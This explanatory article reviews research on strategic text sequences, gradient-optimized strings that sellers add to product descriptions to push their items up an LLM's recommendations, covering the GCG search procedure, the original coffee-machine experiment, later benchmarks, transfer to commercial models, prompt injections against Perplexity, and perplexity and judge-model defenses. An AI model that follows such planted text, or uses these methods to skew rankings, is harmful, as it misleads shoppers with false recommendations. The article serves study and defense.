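# Strategic text sequences: optimized product-page text that changes what language models recommend

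## How text on a product page can steer a language model's recommendations

A strategic text sequence (STS) is a string that a seller adds to a product's description to make a language model rank the product higher in its recommendations. An algorithm chooses the string one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and people usually cannot make sense of the result. Kumar and Lakkaraju introduced the method in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) and tried it on a catalog of fictitious coffee machines.

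### From the shopper's question to the ranked list

Suppose a shopper asks an AI search tool for an affordable coffee machine. A search component first retrieves pages that seem relevant from an index of the web or a shop's own catalog. The system then adds their text to the language model's input next to the question, and the model uses that text, along with what it learned in training, to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

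*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) gave an early formal description of such systems. One model breaks the request into simpler queries, a search engine returns a ranked set of sources for them, and other models summarize the sources and write the response. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes a filtering step after the search, in which the system ranks the sources by their similarity to the query and passes only the top few to the model.

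Kumar and Lakkaraju simplify all this to a single prompt, the full text that the model receives. The prompt starts with a system prompt, in which the operator asks for a numbered list ranked to suit the request. Ten product records follow, with fields such as name, description, price and rating, and then the shopper's question. The model, called an LLM ranker in this role, continues the text one token at a time to produce the ranked list.

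Commercial systems are more elaborate but work in broadly the same way. Google tells website owners that its AI search features retrieve pages from the ordinary search index, run several related searches for each question, and can include product listings in the answer. Amazon's shopping assistant, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, draws on the product catalog, customer reviews and the wider web. In ChatGPT's shopping research feature, a model reads product pages directly, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025).

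Sellers can influence the model through the product descriptions they write, which sit in the middle of the prompt, between the operator's instructions and the shopper's question. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires merchants who submit a product feed to include a description of every item. It recommends a maximum of 5,000 characters, which leaves ample room for a short string. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists product descriptions among the data that ChatGPT considers when it picks products. According to the same help page, ChatGPT may show shoppers a simplified description that it generates, so they may not see the text the model read.

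The model processes the three parts of the prompt as one sequence of tokens. Every token can change the probabilities of the tokens that come after it, even if it conveys nothing about coffee machines.

This works only if the search component retrieves the seller's page, and Kumar and Lakkaraju make the common assumption that it does. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that several benchmarks fix the list of candidates in advance and so test selection but not retrieval. They also cite a simulation of the whole pipeline in which gains at the answer-writing stage could be lost at an earlier stage. An unreadable string presumably does little to help a page get retrieved, and it may hurt.

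### Three kinds of edit

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of adjusting a page so that a search engine places it higher in its list of links. After language models began to write the answers themselves, Aggarwal and colleagues argued that SEO techniques no longer carried over directly. They proposed generative engine optimization (GEO), which is the practice of editing one's own content so that AI search shows it more prominently.

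A seller can change the text in several ways to steer a model's recommendations. An optimized string, such as an STS, has no message, because an algorithm picks its tokens purely for their measured effect on the model's output. In what security researchers call prompt injection, the seller writes a command into the description and hopes that the model will obey it as if it came from the operator. Persuasive rewriting leaves a text that still reads as a description or an argument. Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine versions of it, including a more authoritative tone, added statistics and added quotations. The best raised a source's visibility in the answer by up to 40%.

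Text that persuades a model can be dishonest. *SCI-Defense* (2026) lists fabricated reasoning and review-style testimonials among the texts that reliably promote an item, and gives the example of a hose that such a text moved from tenth place to first. Fluent text can also be optimized. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) introduces CORE, a method that optimizes the text it appends, whether that text is a string, a piece of reasoning or a set of reviews.

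The kind of text a seller uses is a separate matter from the access needed to produce it. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can compute gradients through them, which requires a model whose weights anyone can download. A black-box attacker can at most submit lists and read the rankings that come back. Plain rewriting in a set style needs no contact with the ranker. The STS method is white-box because its search uses gradients.

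### What the string has to achieve

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a phrase gives the probability that the model will write the whole phrase. Kumar and Lakkaraju want the answer to open with the number 1 and the name of the target product, so they look for the string s that minimizes

−log p("1. [target product]" | prompt containing s).

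This quantity is the loss. If the model would write that opening with probability 0.001, the loss is 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If a better string raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22, and it would be zero if the opening were certain. The logarithm also turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the loss. An opening of four tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.81. If one of those tokens drops to 0.001, the probability of the whole opening falls to about 0.0009.

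Aiming only at the answer's opening is practical because the model can score a fixed phrase in one pass, without writing out an answer, and the search does not have to specify the rest of the list, which can take any form once the target is first. But the opening is only a proxy for what the seller wants, which is for the target to be listed first. In Kumar and Lakkaraju's sample answer, the model starts with a polite sentence before listing the target first, so the string put the target at the top without producing the exact opening that the search had aimed at.

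### Greedy coordinate gradient

There are too many possible strings to find s by trying them all. Llama-2, the open model in the experiment, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 90 possible strings of twenty tokens. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore used the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) algorithm from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG improves a string by changing one token at a time, using gradients to choose which changes to test.

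A gradient here is a list of estimates. For one position in the string it contains a number for each token in the vocabulary, which approximates how the loss would change if that token stood there instead. The model's weights make it possible to compute these numbers for all positions together. They are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping one token for another is a jump. Hence the division of labor in the algorithm, with Zou and colleagues' settings:

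1. The string starts as a row of placeholder tokens, twenty in their experiments.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at every position.
3. For each position it shortlists the 256 tokens whose gradients promise the largest fall in the loss. Over twenty positions that makes 5,120 possible swaps.
4. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, builds the 512 strings that result, each with one token changed, and runs the model on every one to get its exact loss.
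5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new string, and the algorithm returns to the second step. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

The entire run of 500 rounds takes 256,000 exact scorings, whereas testing every token at every position would take 640,000 for a single round. However, the search is not guaranteed to find the best possible string. In Zou and colleagues' version of the algorithm, the best candidate in each batch replaces the current string even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

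Considering all positions at once makes a large difference. AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm, is similar but picks one position before looking for replacements. Zou and colleagues tested both algorithms, with the same number of candidates per round, on finding inputs that would make the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

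Kumar and Lakkaraju describe GCG less precisely than the original paper does. In their account, each iteration picks a random token in the string and replaces it with one of the k tokens with the highest gradient. Read literally, this omits the exact scoring and the choice of the best candidate, which correct the gradient's errors. It also reverses a sign, since the useful tokens are those with the most negative gradients. These mistakes are probably only in the paper's description, because Nimase and colleagues, who ran the released code, describe its search as GCG.

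The loss does not reward readable text, so the strings tend to be gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It equals e raised to the average negative log probability per token. Perplexity is 20 for a sentence whose tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 20, compared with 10,000 for a jumble whose tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 10,000. Perplexity filters are based on the idea that a platform can compute this value for every description it receives.

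### Making the string hold up when the prompt changes

Current language models are still sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists the options. Kong and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-6, rank six versions of a product for each of 80 invented brands. The version that CORE had rewritten came first for 73.8% of brands under one fixed order of links and for 93.8% under the reverse order. A string tuned to one order may therefore rely on that order, but a seller cannot control where the product will appear in the list.

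Kumar and Lakkaraju's remedy is to shuffle the product list at every iteration and optimize the string against the new order. Ten products can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so the search covers only a small fraction of them, but a token that helps under just one order tends to be replaced when the order changes. In effect, the search minimizes the average loss over random orders. Zou and colleagues had similarly added up gradients and losses over 25 prompts to find a single suffix that worked for all of them.

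Shuffling varies only the order of the products. The system prompt, the shopper's question and the nine competing descriptions stay the same throughout the search, although a seller would not know any of them for certain. A string transfers if it still works under a prompt or model it was not optimized for. Transfer is especially important for a white-box method, which needs the model's weights. Sellers do not have the weights of ChatGPT or Gemini, so they would have to optimize the string on an open model.

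Kumar and Lakkaraju rely on Zou and colleagues for evidence that suffixes optimized on open models can also work on closed ones, though the results varied widely. Counting an attack as successful if any one of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. These figures are weak evidence about product rankings today because the models date from 2023 and the task was to elicit harmful answers. Zou and colleagues also found that a longer search could make transfer worse, as the suffix began to overfit the models used to build it.

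### How the aim differs from a jailbreak

Zou and colleagues designed GCG to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. They used an affirmative opening as the target phrase, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the same algorithm but changed the target phrase to the first line of a list of product recommendations.

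An STS also differs from a jailbreak in that a third party, not the user, writes the hostile text and plants it in material that the system fetches to answer the user's honest question.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against this manipulation, since recommending a coffee machine doesn't break any rules. A filter that checks answers for dangerous content would also miss it, because the answer is an ordinary numbered list of products. Observers couldn't detect the manipulation from the answer unless they knew how the model ranks the same products without the string.

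## The original experiment with fictitious coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju tested their method on Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. They wrote the records of their ten invented coffee machines in JSON, a format that labels each value with a field name. The fields include the machine's capacity and the kind of buyer it suits. Prices vary widely. FrenchPress Classic costs $29 and Grind&Brew Plus costs $349. The shopper always makes the same request for an affordable machine.

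For each product they wanted to promote, the researchers ran 2,000 iterations of the GCG search. They then compared 200 of the model's answers with the string in the product's record to 200 without it. They needed many answers of each kind because language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different lists.

Kumar and Lakkaraju score an answer by ranking the products in the order it first mentions them. A product that the answer leaves out gets a rank below tenth place. This rule matters because the lists can be short. The one sample answer in the paper recommends only three of the ten machines. If that is typical, most sellers first need to get their product onto the list.

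### An expensive machine and a mid-priced one

The first target was ColdBrew Master, which costs $199. Llama-2 almost never recommended it, which Kumar and Lakkaraju attributed to its price. During the search for the string, it went from unlisted to first place within the first 100 of 2,000 iterations. With the finished string in its product record, it came first in most of the evaluations.

Kumar and Lakkaraju anticipate the objection that people who want a cheap coffee machine are unlikely to buy a $199 one, even if it is at the top of the list. They therefore repeated the experiment with QuickBrew Express, which costs $89 and usually ranked second. Its rank got worse for a few iterations, then rose to first within 1,000 iterations and stayed there for the rest of the run.

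The QuickBrew Express case is probably closer to what a real seller would care about, since the product is a plausible purchase and has one main rival to overtake. The change is also too large to be chance. Without the string, QuickBrew Express never came first in the 200 evaluations, which suggests its chance of doing so was below about 1.5%. With the string, it came first with high probability, according to the paper.

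The difference between 100 and 1,000 iterations could easily be luck, because GCG picks its candidates partly at random and Kumar and Lakkaraju do not report repeated runs. It doesn't show, for instance, that a product already near the top is harder to promote. For the same reason, the 200 evaluations measure how reliable one particular string is, but are little evidence of how often a new search would find an equally good one.

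In all these results, the ten products stayed in the same order during the search and the evaluation, so the test prompt was the same one GCG had optimized the string for. This shows that such strings exist and that GCG can find them, but a seller would also need to know whether the string still works when the prompt is different.

### The sample answer

The sample answer comes from a run with the string in ColdBrew Master's record. It ranks that machine first, SingleServe Wonder ($59) second and Grind&Brew Plus ($349) third. It omits FrenchPress Classic, although that machine is in the prompt and costs only $29. According to the answer, the ranking reflects the shopper's request for an affordable machine, and ColdBrew Master and SingleServe Wonder are "both relatively inexpensive options".

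The shopper therefore gets a false reason along with the bad recommendation. The search targeted only the opening of the list. Llama-2 added the justification itself, presumably because an explanation is likely to follow such a list. The shopper also doesn't see the string, which sits at the end of the field describing the ideal buyer, because the answer repeats the contents of that field without it.

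Llama-2 put the $349 Grind&Brew Plus in third place, which fits poorly with the paper's explanation. If it left out ColdBrew Master because $199 was too expensive, it should have left out Grind&Brew Plus too. The string may have disrupted the rest of the list, or Llama-2 may have been bad at judging affordability to begin with, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which. If Llama-2 was bad at judging affordability, the string had only a weak preference to overcome, and it might have less effect on a model that gave more weight to the shopper's budget.

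### What happens when the list is shuffled

Kumar and Lakkaraju also ran 200 evaluations, shuffling the list each time. For each order, they compared the product's rank with and without the string. They counted an advantage if the string improved the rank and a disadvantage if it worsened it.

They first tested the strings they had optimized on one fixed product order. ColdBrew Master ranked higher in about 40% of evaluations, the same in about 60%, and lower in a tiny fraction. With 200 evaluations, the margin of error on the 40% is roughly 7 percentage points. QuickBrew Express rose about as often as it fell, so its string had no overall benefit.

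The two products' results are less different than they look, because the products started from different positions. ColdBrew Master was almost never on the list without the string, so its rank could hardly get worse. In most of the 60%, it was probably missing both with and without the string. QuickBrew Express usually started in second place, where it could gain only one position but could lose several. The measure also doesn't account for the size of a change, so a rise from absent to first counts the same as a rise from third to second.

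Each comparison is between two randomly generated answers, so even a string with no effect would produce some advantages and some disadvantages by chance, in about equal numbers. QuickBrew Express shows this pattern. The published counts are consistent with its string helping under some product orderings and hurting under others, but also with it having little effect once the order changed.

Kumar and Lakkaraju then optimized new strings, this time shuffling the list at every iteration of the search. On shuffled lists, the new strings gave both products an advantage significantly more often than the old ones had, and rarely a disadvantage. They show these results only in plots, without percentages in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Their introduction says that ColdBrew Master went from not being recommended to being the top recommendation across 200 shuffled evaluations.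 They presumably mean with the new string, since the old one helped in only about 40% of cases.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, especially for QuickBrew Express, which started high enough that it could have fallen. It is also a fair test of robustness to order, because the search covered so few of the possible orders that nearly every order in the evaluation had not been used in the search.

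ColdBrew Master's place in the prompt can't be the main reason the model didn't recommend it without the string, because it was also missing from the recommendations when the list was shuffled. The check was useful because the data file that Kumar and Lakkaraju released with their code lists the machines in order of rising price. With that order, a model that favors items early in a list would seem to favor cheap ones.

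### What the design leaves untested

The search and the evaluation used the same prompt, apart from the order of the products. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the string would still work if the request were worded differently, a new competitor were added or another product's price changed. The results are best read as an upper estimate of how much this search could change Llama-2's recommendations, given nearly perfect knowledge of the prompt.

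The invented products may also have made the rankings easier to shift. Llama-2 could not have learned about ColdBrew Master in training, so it had only the record in the prompt to use. Real shoppers often ask about products from well-known brands, and a model may have learned from years of reviews of those products. That knowledge would probably make some rankings harder to shift, but the experiment did not test this with real brands.

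The experiment also lacks a comparison text. Kumar and Lakkaraju compare a record that contains the string only with the same record without it. They do not try a random string of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes from merely disrupting the record, or an ordinary sentence that praises the machine's value for money. If such a sentence worked as well, a seller would have little reason to run an optimization algorithm. Only one of the ten sellers adds a string, and the paper does not test what happens when several do so at once.

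The paper reports results only for Llama-2, which was already dated by the end of 2024, so it is an assumption that they transfer to closed models. Kumar and Lakkaraju also assume that the product page has been retrieved, so the success rates apply only to pages already in the prompt.

The experiment clearly showed that an algorithm built for jailbreaks could also control a product ranking in Llama-2, which had been an open question. But it gives almost no basis for estimating how often the method would work in a commercial shopping tool.

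### The released code and the results that never appeared

A later version of the project may have narrowed some of these gaps. The code's README file, which survives in a fork (another user's copy of the repository), describes a broader study than the paper, with catalogs of books and cameras as well as coffee machines, and a collection of political articles. In it, Kumar and Lakkaraju write that the strings significantly raised the visibility of "several products and articles", but that phrase doesn't show how many they tried or how many failed.

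The code also has two modes. In the first, the program optimizes and tests a string on the same open model, as in the paper. In the second, which is for transfer, the program optimizes the string on open models such as Llama and Vicuna, and the user then tests it on a model available only through a paid interface, such as GPT-3.5. This would directly test the paper's most important untested assumption, but the README gives no success rates for transfer or for any of the new catalogs.

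Kumar and Lakkaraju do not seem to have published these results. The latest version of their preprint dates from September 2024, and its abstract mentions only the coffee machines. In November 2025 Lakkaraju's CV still listed the study as a working paper, with no journal or conference version, and in December 2025 Kumar's website still listed it as a preprint. The existence of a transfer mode is therefore evidence that they worked on the problem, but not that they succeeded.

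The code gives an idea of the cost. The researchers used Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, data-center hardware that anyone can rent. A seller would need some technical skill and a modest budget, and could run the search without contacting the shopping platform.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) reused the catalogs in *StealthRank* to compare ranking attacks on ten-item lists. They first had ChatGPT turn the JSON records into ordinary prose.

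### The authors' conclusions about competition and safeguards

Kumar and Lakkaraju conclude that a seller who can manipulate recommendations gains a considerable advantage over rivals, and that this could distort competition and give shoppers a skewed picture of the products on offer. In the README, they extend the concern to political content, which they worry could make public opinion less impartial. These conclusions extrapolate from the experiment, which measured positions in a list and involved no shoppers.

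The researchers are somewhat ambivalent about the technique. They describe promoting a product as a more benign use of adversarial algorithms than eliciting harmful answers, and compare it to search engine optimization, which is a legal and established business. But they also call for safeguards against using it for unfair advantage and strongly discourage unethical or malicious use of their findings. They propose future work on the ethical limits of such strings, guidelines for their responsible use, and countermeasures. They did not test a countermeasure, although they knew of perplexity filters and cite attacks that evade these filters by producing more natural text.

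Part of the difficulty is deciding what a safeguard should protect. Lakkaraju told Samuel Greengard, who covered the research for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that it "often isn't clear" what should appear at the top of search results. The two coffee machines illustrate the problem. Someone who asks for an affordable machine has good reason to complain if a $199 model comes first and a $29 one is missing. If an $89 machine moves from second place to first, the new list may be just as reasonable as the old one, in which case a platform could object only to the method the seller used.

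## Later laboratory tests of strength, transfer and detection

Three later papers tested STS on newer open models, and it did far worse than in the original experiment. Two propose rival methods and use STS as a baseline, and the third benchmarks many methods. All three share an author, Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University, so they are not independent.

### Mean ranks in the papers with rival methods

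Tang and colleagues developed StealthRank, which also uses gradients but rewards fluent text and penalizes promotional words. They compared it with STS on four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, with the target product at a random place in the list. In ten-item lists from Kumar and Lakkaraju's catalogs, products with an STS had a mean rank between 3.5 (on Llama-3.1-8B) and 5.8 (on Vicuna-7B). Products with StealthRank text had mean ranks between 1.5 and 2.5.

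A product placed at random in a ten-item list has an average rank of 5.5. By that standard, STS helped on Llama and had no effect on Vicuna, but the comparison includes no ranks for unedited descriptions, so the actual gain is unknown. The pattern also did not hold on a second dataset with eight-item lists, where random placement averages 4.5. Mean ranks with STS ranged from 3.64 to 5.18, and Llama went from the model where STS worked best, out of four, to the one where it worked worst.

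Tang and colleagues had STS score 20 candidate strings at each step, compared with 512 in Zou and colleagues' settings for GCG. They did this to be fair to StealthRank, which handles only five texts at a time. That is reasonable for comparing the two methods with searches of similar size, but it may understate what STS can do with a larger search.

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the second rival, Rank Anything First (RAF). RAF writes text from left to right and weighs each token's effect on the ranking against readability. The researchers tested it on the same four models, shuffling the lists and repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. STS had mean ranks between 5.59 and 6.91, and RAF between 2.36 and 5.33.

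All twelve of the STS mean ranks are worse than 5.5, the baseline Xing and colleagues use for unedited products. This would mean that the strings lowered the products' rankings if the baseline were right, but Xing and colleagues calculated it rather than measuring it. It holds only if the model lists all ten products every time. If the model omits some, and the scoring places those below tenth, the average for unedited products is also worse than 5.5.

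The same paper includes a variant that serves as a rough substitute for the missing control. In this variant, RAF optimized its text only for readability, not to promote the product. On Llama-3.1-8B, the variant's mean rank was 5.81, while STS averaged 6.46. STS still looks useless in this test, but the apparent harm is smaller than a comparison with the 5.5 baseline suggests.

The two papers disagree even more about StealthRank. On coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B, its mean rank was 1.8 in Tang and colleagues' test and 7.34 in Xing and colleagues'. Xing and colleagues say that the earlier evaluations always put the target last, but Tang and colleagues describe doing so only during the search. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a reason not to rely heavily on any single mean rank.

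### A benchmark with one protocol

Nimase and colleagues built GEO-Bench to remove such differences. It tests 15 methods with the same ranking prompt and uses each item in a list as the target in turn. The ranker receives each list in ten random orders, with and without the edit, and the benchmark compares the target's median ranks. The normalized rank gain is the number of places gained divided by one less than the list length, so it is 1 if the target moves from last to first and 0 if its rank doesn't change.

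The gain for STS on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.022. In a ten-item list, that is 0.013 × 9, or about 0.12 of a place, and the upper end of the interval is only a fifth of a place. The 30 targets gained between three and four places in total, and none moved to first. The search had used this same model's gradients, so poor transfer between models can't explain the small gain.

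There were only 30 targets because the released STS code produced valid strings on just one of the benchmark's five datasets. That dataset consists of three ten-product catalogs that Kumar and Lakkaraju had released. The code produced no valid strings on four other catalogs from the same researchers. This may be a software problem rather than a limit of the method, but it makes STS harder to use than the original paper suggests.

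The table compares STS with four other methods on these 30 target products, and none of the five did well. Tree search uses a language model to propose promotional sentences, tests them on the ranker and develops the best ones further. Pfrommer and colleagues adapted it to product rankings and also tried it on a live search engine. Content Improvement is a single rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, without access to the ranker.

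| Method | Normalized rank gain | Places gained | Perplexity relative to the original | Edited texts with a promotional keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.013 | 0.12 | 8.97 | 3% |
| RAF | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 27% |
| StealthRank | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4.30 | 70% |
| Tree search | 0.050 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Content Improvement | 0.052 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 70% |

STS comes last, but even the best method gains less than half a place. With only three catalogs, the exact order of the methods is uncertain. Tree search averages 0.179 over all five datasets, but comparing that with the 0.013 for STS would be misleading because the other datasets include lists that are much easier to change.

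Although Hu worked on both rival methods, they gain less in the benchmark than several simple rewrites do. Over the five datasets, StealthRank gains 0.031 and RAF 0.026.

### Why the results are so far from the original

In the original experiment, the strings moved products that had been unlisted or in second place to first. Later tests didn't reproduce this result, and several differences in method could explain why. Kumar and Lakkaraju used Llama-2, while the later papers used other models. GEO-Bench also ran the search for 500 iterations instead of 2,000, and in the original experiment it had taken up to 1,000 iterations to move QuickBrew Express to first place.

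The difference in prompts is probably more important. The original experiment used the same prompt to optimize the text and to evaluate it. GEO-Bench optimized the text with the prompt in the STS code but evaluated it with a different one, because a seller would not know the platform's wording. The new prompt also tells the model to rank every product. In the original experiment, Llama-2 could leave products out, so ColdBrew Master had a lot of room to rise in the rankings.

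The median can also hide some effects. Suppose a product normally ranks ninth, and a string lifts it to first in four of the ten orders but has no effect in the other six. The median rank is still ninth, so the benchmark records no gain, even though the seller would benefit.

Nimase and colleagues tested how much the evaluation matters by scoring the same StealthRank texts twice on the same model. The mean gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own script and 0.05 under the shared protocol. On Kumar and Lakkaraju's three catalogs, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03, or from almost four places to about a quarter of a place.

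StealthRank's script formatted Llama-3.1's input with Llama-2's chat template, the markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins. It also laid out the products and worded the request differently, and did not take a median over ten orders. Nimase and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unknown. They also did not rescore the original STS strings this way, but the check makes it plausible that much of the original effect depended on the exact prompt.

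During their own searches, Tang and colleagues saw that optimized text can be fragile. In two examples, changing one word dropped a product from first place to not being mentioned at all.

These results suggest that STS is weak when the prompt is unknown, but they don't refute Kumar and Lakkaraju, who showed what a search can achieve with a known prompt. Nimase and colleagues note that gradient methods might catch up if the search used the deployed prompt or many different prompts, but they did not test this.

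### Transfer to commercial models

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* reports much better results for STS. The test added strings optimized on Llama-3.1-8B to the listings of products from Amazon's Home & Kitchen category and had four commercial models rank the products. The last row of the table shows what a random order of ten products would give.

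| Ranker | Target in top five | Target in top three | Target first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 53.0% | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude 4 | 57.0% | 45.0% | 33.5% |
| Grok 3 | 52.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| Random order | 50% | 30% | 10% |

The target is always the last item the search retrieved. The models mostly kept the retrieval order, so the paper gives a success rate of 0% without an edit. *SCI-Defense*, which repeats this setup with GPT-4o-mini on six Amazon categories, reports that 7.1% of unedited targets reached the top three. The true baseline is therefore probably low but not zero.

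A product that starts in last place can only move up. If a string only stopped the model from following the retrieval order, and the product then landed in any position with equal probability, it would reach the top five half the time. The top-five rates for STS are barely higher than that. But the first-place rates are about three times the random rate, so this kind of disruption can't be the whole explanation. A random string of the same length would have been a useful control.

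GEO-Bench found no transfer to GPT-4o-mini, where the gain for STS was −0.002. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest ranker to influence, and no method gained more than 0.099 on it. The two tests may also have produced different results because STS mainly helps products at the bottom of a list whose order the model would otherwise copy. GEO-Bench shuffles the lists and uses every product as a target, which would mostly remove such an effect. But the tests also used different products and prompts, so this explanation is only a guess.

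The bottom of the list is a realistic case to test, because sellers there have the most to gain from cheating. The CORE experiment may therefore fairly represent a platform that passes search results to the model in order. It is much less informative about a platform that shuffles them.

Xing and colleagues tested whether their own texts for cameras transferred to other models. RAF's mean rank was 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, where they had optimized the texts, and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other open models. On GPT-5.1, a closed model from November 2025, it was 5.76, about what an unedited product would get. They describe reliable attacks on closed models as an open problem. They did not try STS on GPT-5.1, but there is little reason to expect its gibberish to transfer better than RAF's readable text, which was much more effective on the open models.

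### Detecting the strings

STS is easy to detect. In GEO-Bench, the edited descriptions had about nine times the perplexity of the originals. Tang and colleagues measured the strings alone and found perplexities from about 2,400 to over 140,000 on the same catalogs. Xing and colleagues measured the string together with the description and found perplexities between 26 and 240, because the ordinary text lowers the average. A filter that averages over a whole description could therefore miss a short string in a long listing. The perplexity filter in *SCI-Defense* avoids this by scoring ten tokens at a time and using the worst score.

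A keyword filter was ineffective at detecting STSs in a test by Nimase and colleagues. Only one of the 30 descriptions with an STS contained any of the filter's 78 promotional words and phrases.

They also had a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, decide whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. It flagged every STS edit. They set the threshold to flag an average of 6% of unedited descriptions across the five datasets, but the rate would have been higher for honest sellers in these catalogs. Even with the threshold set for 5%, the judge flagged five of the 30 unedited descriptions. However, its scores separated edited from unedited descriptions almost perfectly, so a threshold chosen for these catalogs could have caught the strings with few false alarms.

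People would probably notice the strings too. Xing and colleagues left STS out of their human comparison because its language was so obviously unnatural.

### Fluent text is harder to filter

Most of the fluent edits in GEO-Bench had lower perplexity than the original descriptions, so a perplexity filter would let them through. At the 6% threshold, the judge flagged only 31% of the Content Improvement rewrites and 10% of the rewrites in a more authoritative tone. After filtering, the average gain from the authoritative rewrites fell from 0.083 to 0.078.

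Tree search was even harder to stop when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the sentences. The judge flagged 22% of the sentences, and the method kept 0.136 of its 0.177 gain. Adding the keyword filter reduced the remaining gain to 0.081, but the two filters together flagged 10% of unedited descriptions. A seller who wants to avoid detection therefore has better options than STS, and they don't require access to the ranker's weights.

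*SCI-Defense* detects persuasive text by having a judge model score each listing on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, comparisons with rivals and a story that leads to a recommendation. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason. It detected 89.6% of CORE's reasoning texts and 96.2% of its review texts, and flagged 1.2% of honest listings. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product or web page into the top three.

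Even a false positive rate of 1.2% would flag many honest listings in a large shop. Suppose 1,000 of a million listings are manipulated. A detector with these rates would catch about 930 of them and flag about 12,000 honest ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. A platform would need a further check before it punished anyone.

The persuasion judge doesn't work on optimized strings because they contain no argument to score. It flagged none of 1,776 released StealthRank texts. The perplexity filter caught 22% of them, using a threshold chosen on other data. The researchers did not test STS strings, which would probably be easier to catch because they are much less fluent. The system is also poor at detecting fluent text that contains no argument. It caught under 1% of texts that listed every imaginable use for a product, although these texts improved the product's rank in 17.5%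 of cases.

According to the paper, SCI-Defense is already in use at topcited.ai. Haohan Wang, a co-author who also co-wrote the CORE paper, lists that company as an affiliation, so there is a commercial interest in the results. The tests used GPT-4o-mini to write the attacks, rank the products and judge the text, which may have made detection easier. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results were slightly better, but both models come from OpenAI.

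### Defending a model whose answer looks harmless

Much work on adversarial robustness, the study of how models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail, concerns harmful answers. Its usual defenses, refusal training and output filters, don't catch a manipulated product list because the list contains nothing harmful. Safety classifiers can also miss the text that causes the manipulation, since a flattering product review isn't dangerous. In *SCI-Defense*, a safety classifier that read the manipulated listings flagged at most 0.3% of them.

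A defense therefore has to examine the retrieved text or test the ranking. Perplexity filters and judge models examine the text. To test the ranking, a platform can rank the same products in several orders and combine the results, which should weaken any string that works only in certain positions. It can also paraphrase every description before ranking. *SCI-Defense* found in a smaller test that paraphrasing blocked 98 of 105 successful attacks, but it also pushed 43 of the 1,078 honest products out of the top three, while the detector pushed out 6.

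Neither GEO-Bench nor *SCI-Defense* tested attackers who optimized their text against the detector. RAF's search includes readability as a goal, and a seller could add a judge's score in the same way. The detection rates are therefore best read as results against sellers who don't know about the filter or don't adapt to it.

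## Evidence from live search engines and the effects on competition

Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test their strings on a commercial search engine. Other researchers have changed what such engines recommend, using ordinary language rather than strings generated by GCG. Their results support the general point that text on a web page can sway a deployed model, but they are not evidence that an STS would work on one.

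### Pages read by Perplexity's online model

For *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues collected manufacturers' pages for real products in 50 categories, with eight brands in each. In every category, they picked the product the model ranked lowest and used tree search to write a prompt injection to promote it.

Researchers developed a set of injections on GPT-4 Turbo and then tested them on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could read web pages. They hosted edited copies of the product pages at random addresses, each with the injection repeated 15 times, and gave the model the links. The promoted products rose by an average of 2.89 places out of a possible seven, a little over half of the distance to first place. They had risen by 5 places on GPT-4 Turbo.

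The injections therefore kept much of their effect on a system whose workings Pfrommer and colleagues couldn't see. But the researchers supplied the links themselves, which skipped the retrieval step, and they tried Perplexity's full search tool in only a few examples.

The experiment also suggests that a model's knowledge of real brands does not protect a ranking from injections. Without injections, GPT-4 Turbo relied heavily on product names, and the page text had little effect on its rankings. Injections still moved its rankings further than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the average gain was 3.38 places.

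### Bing, Perplexity's search tool and chatbot plugins

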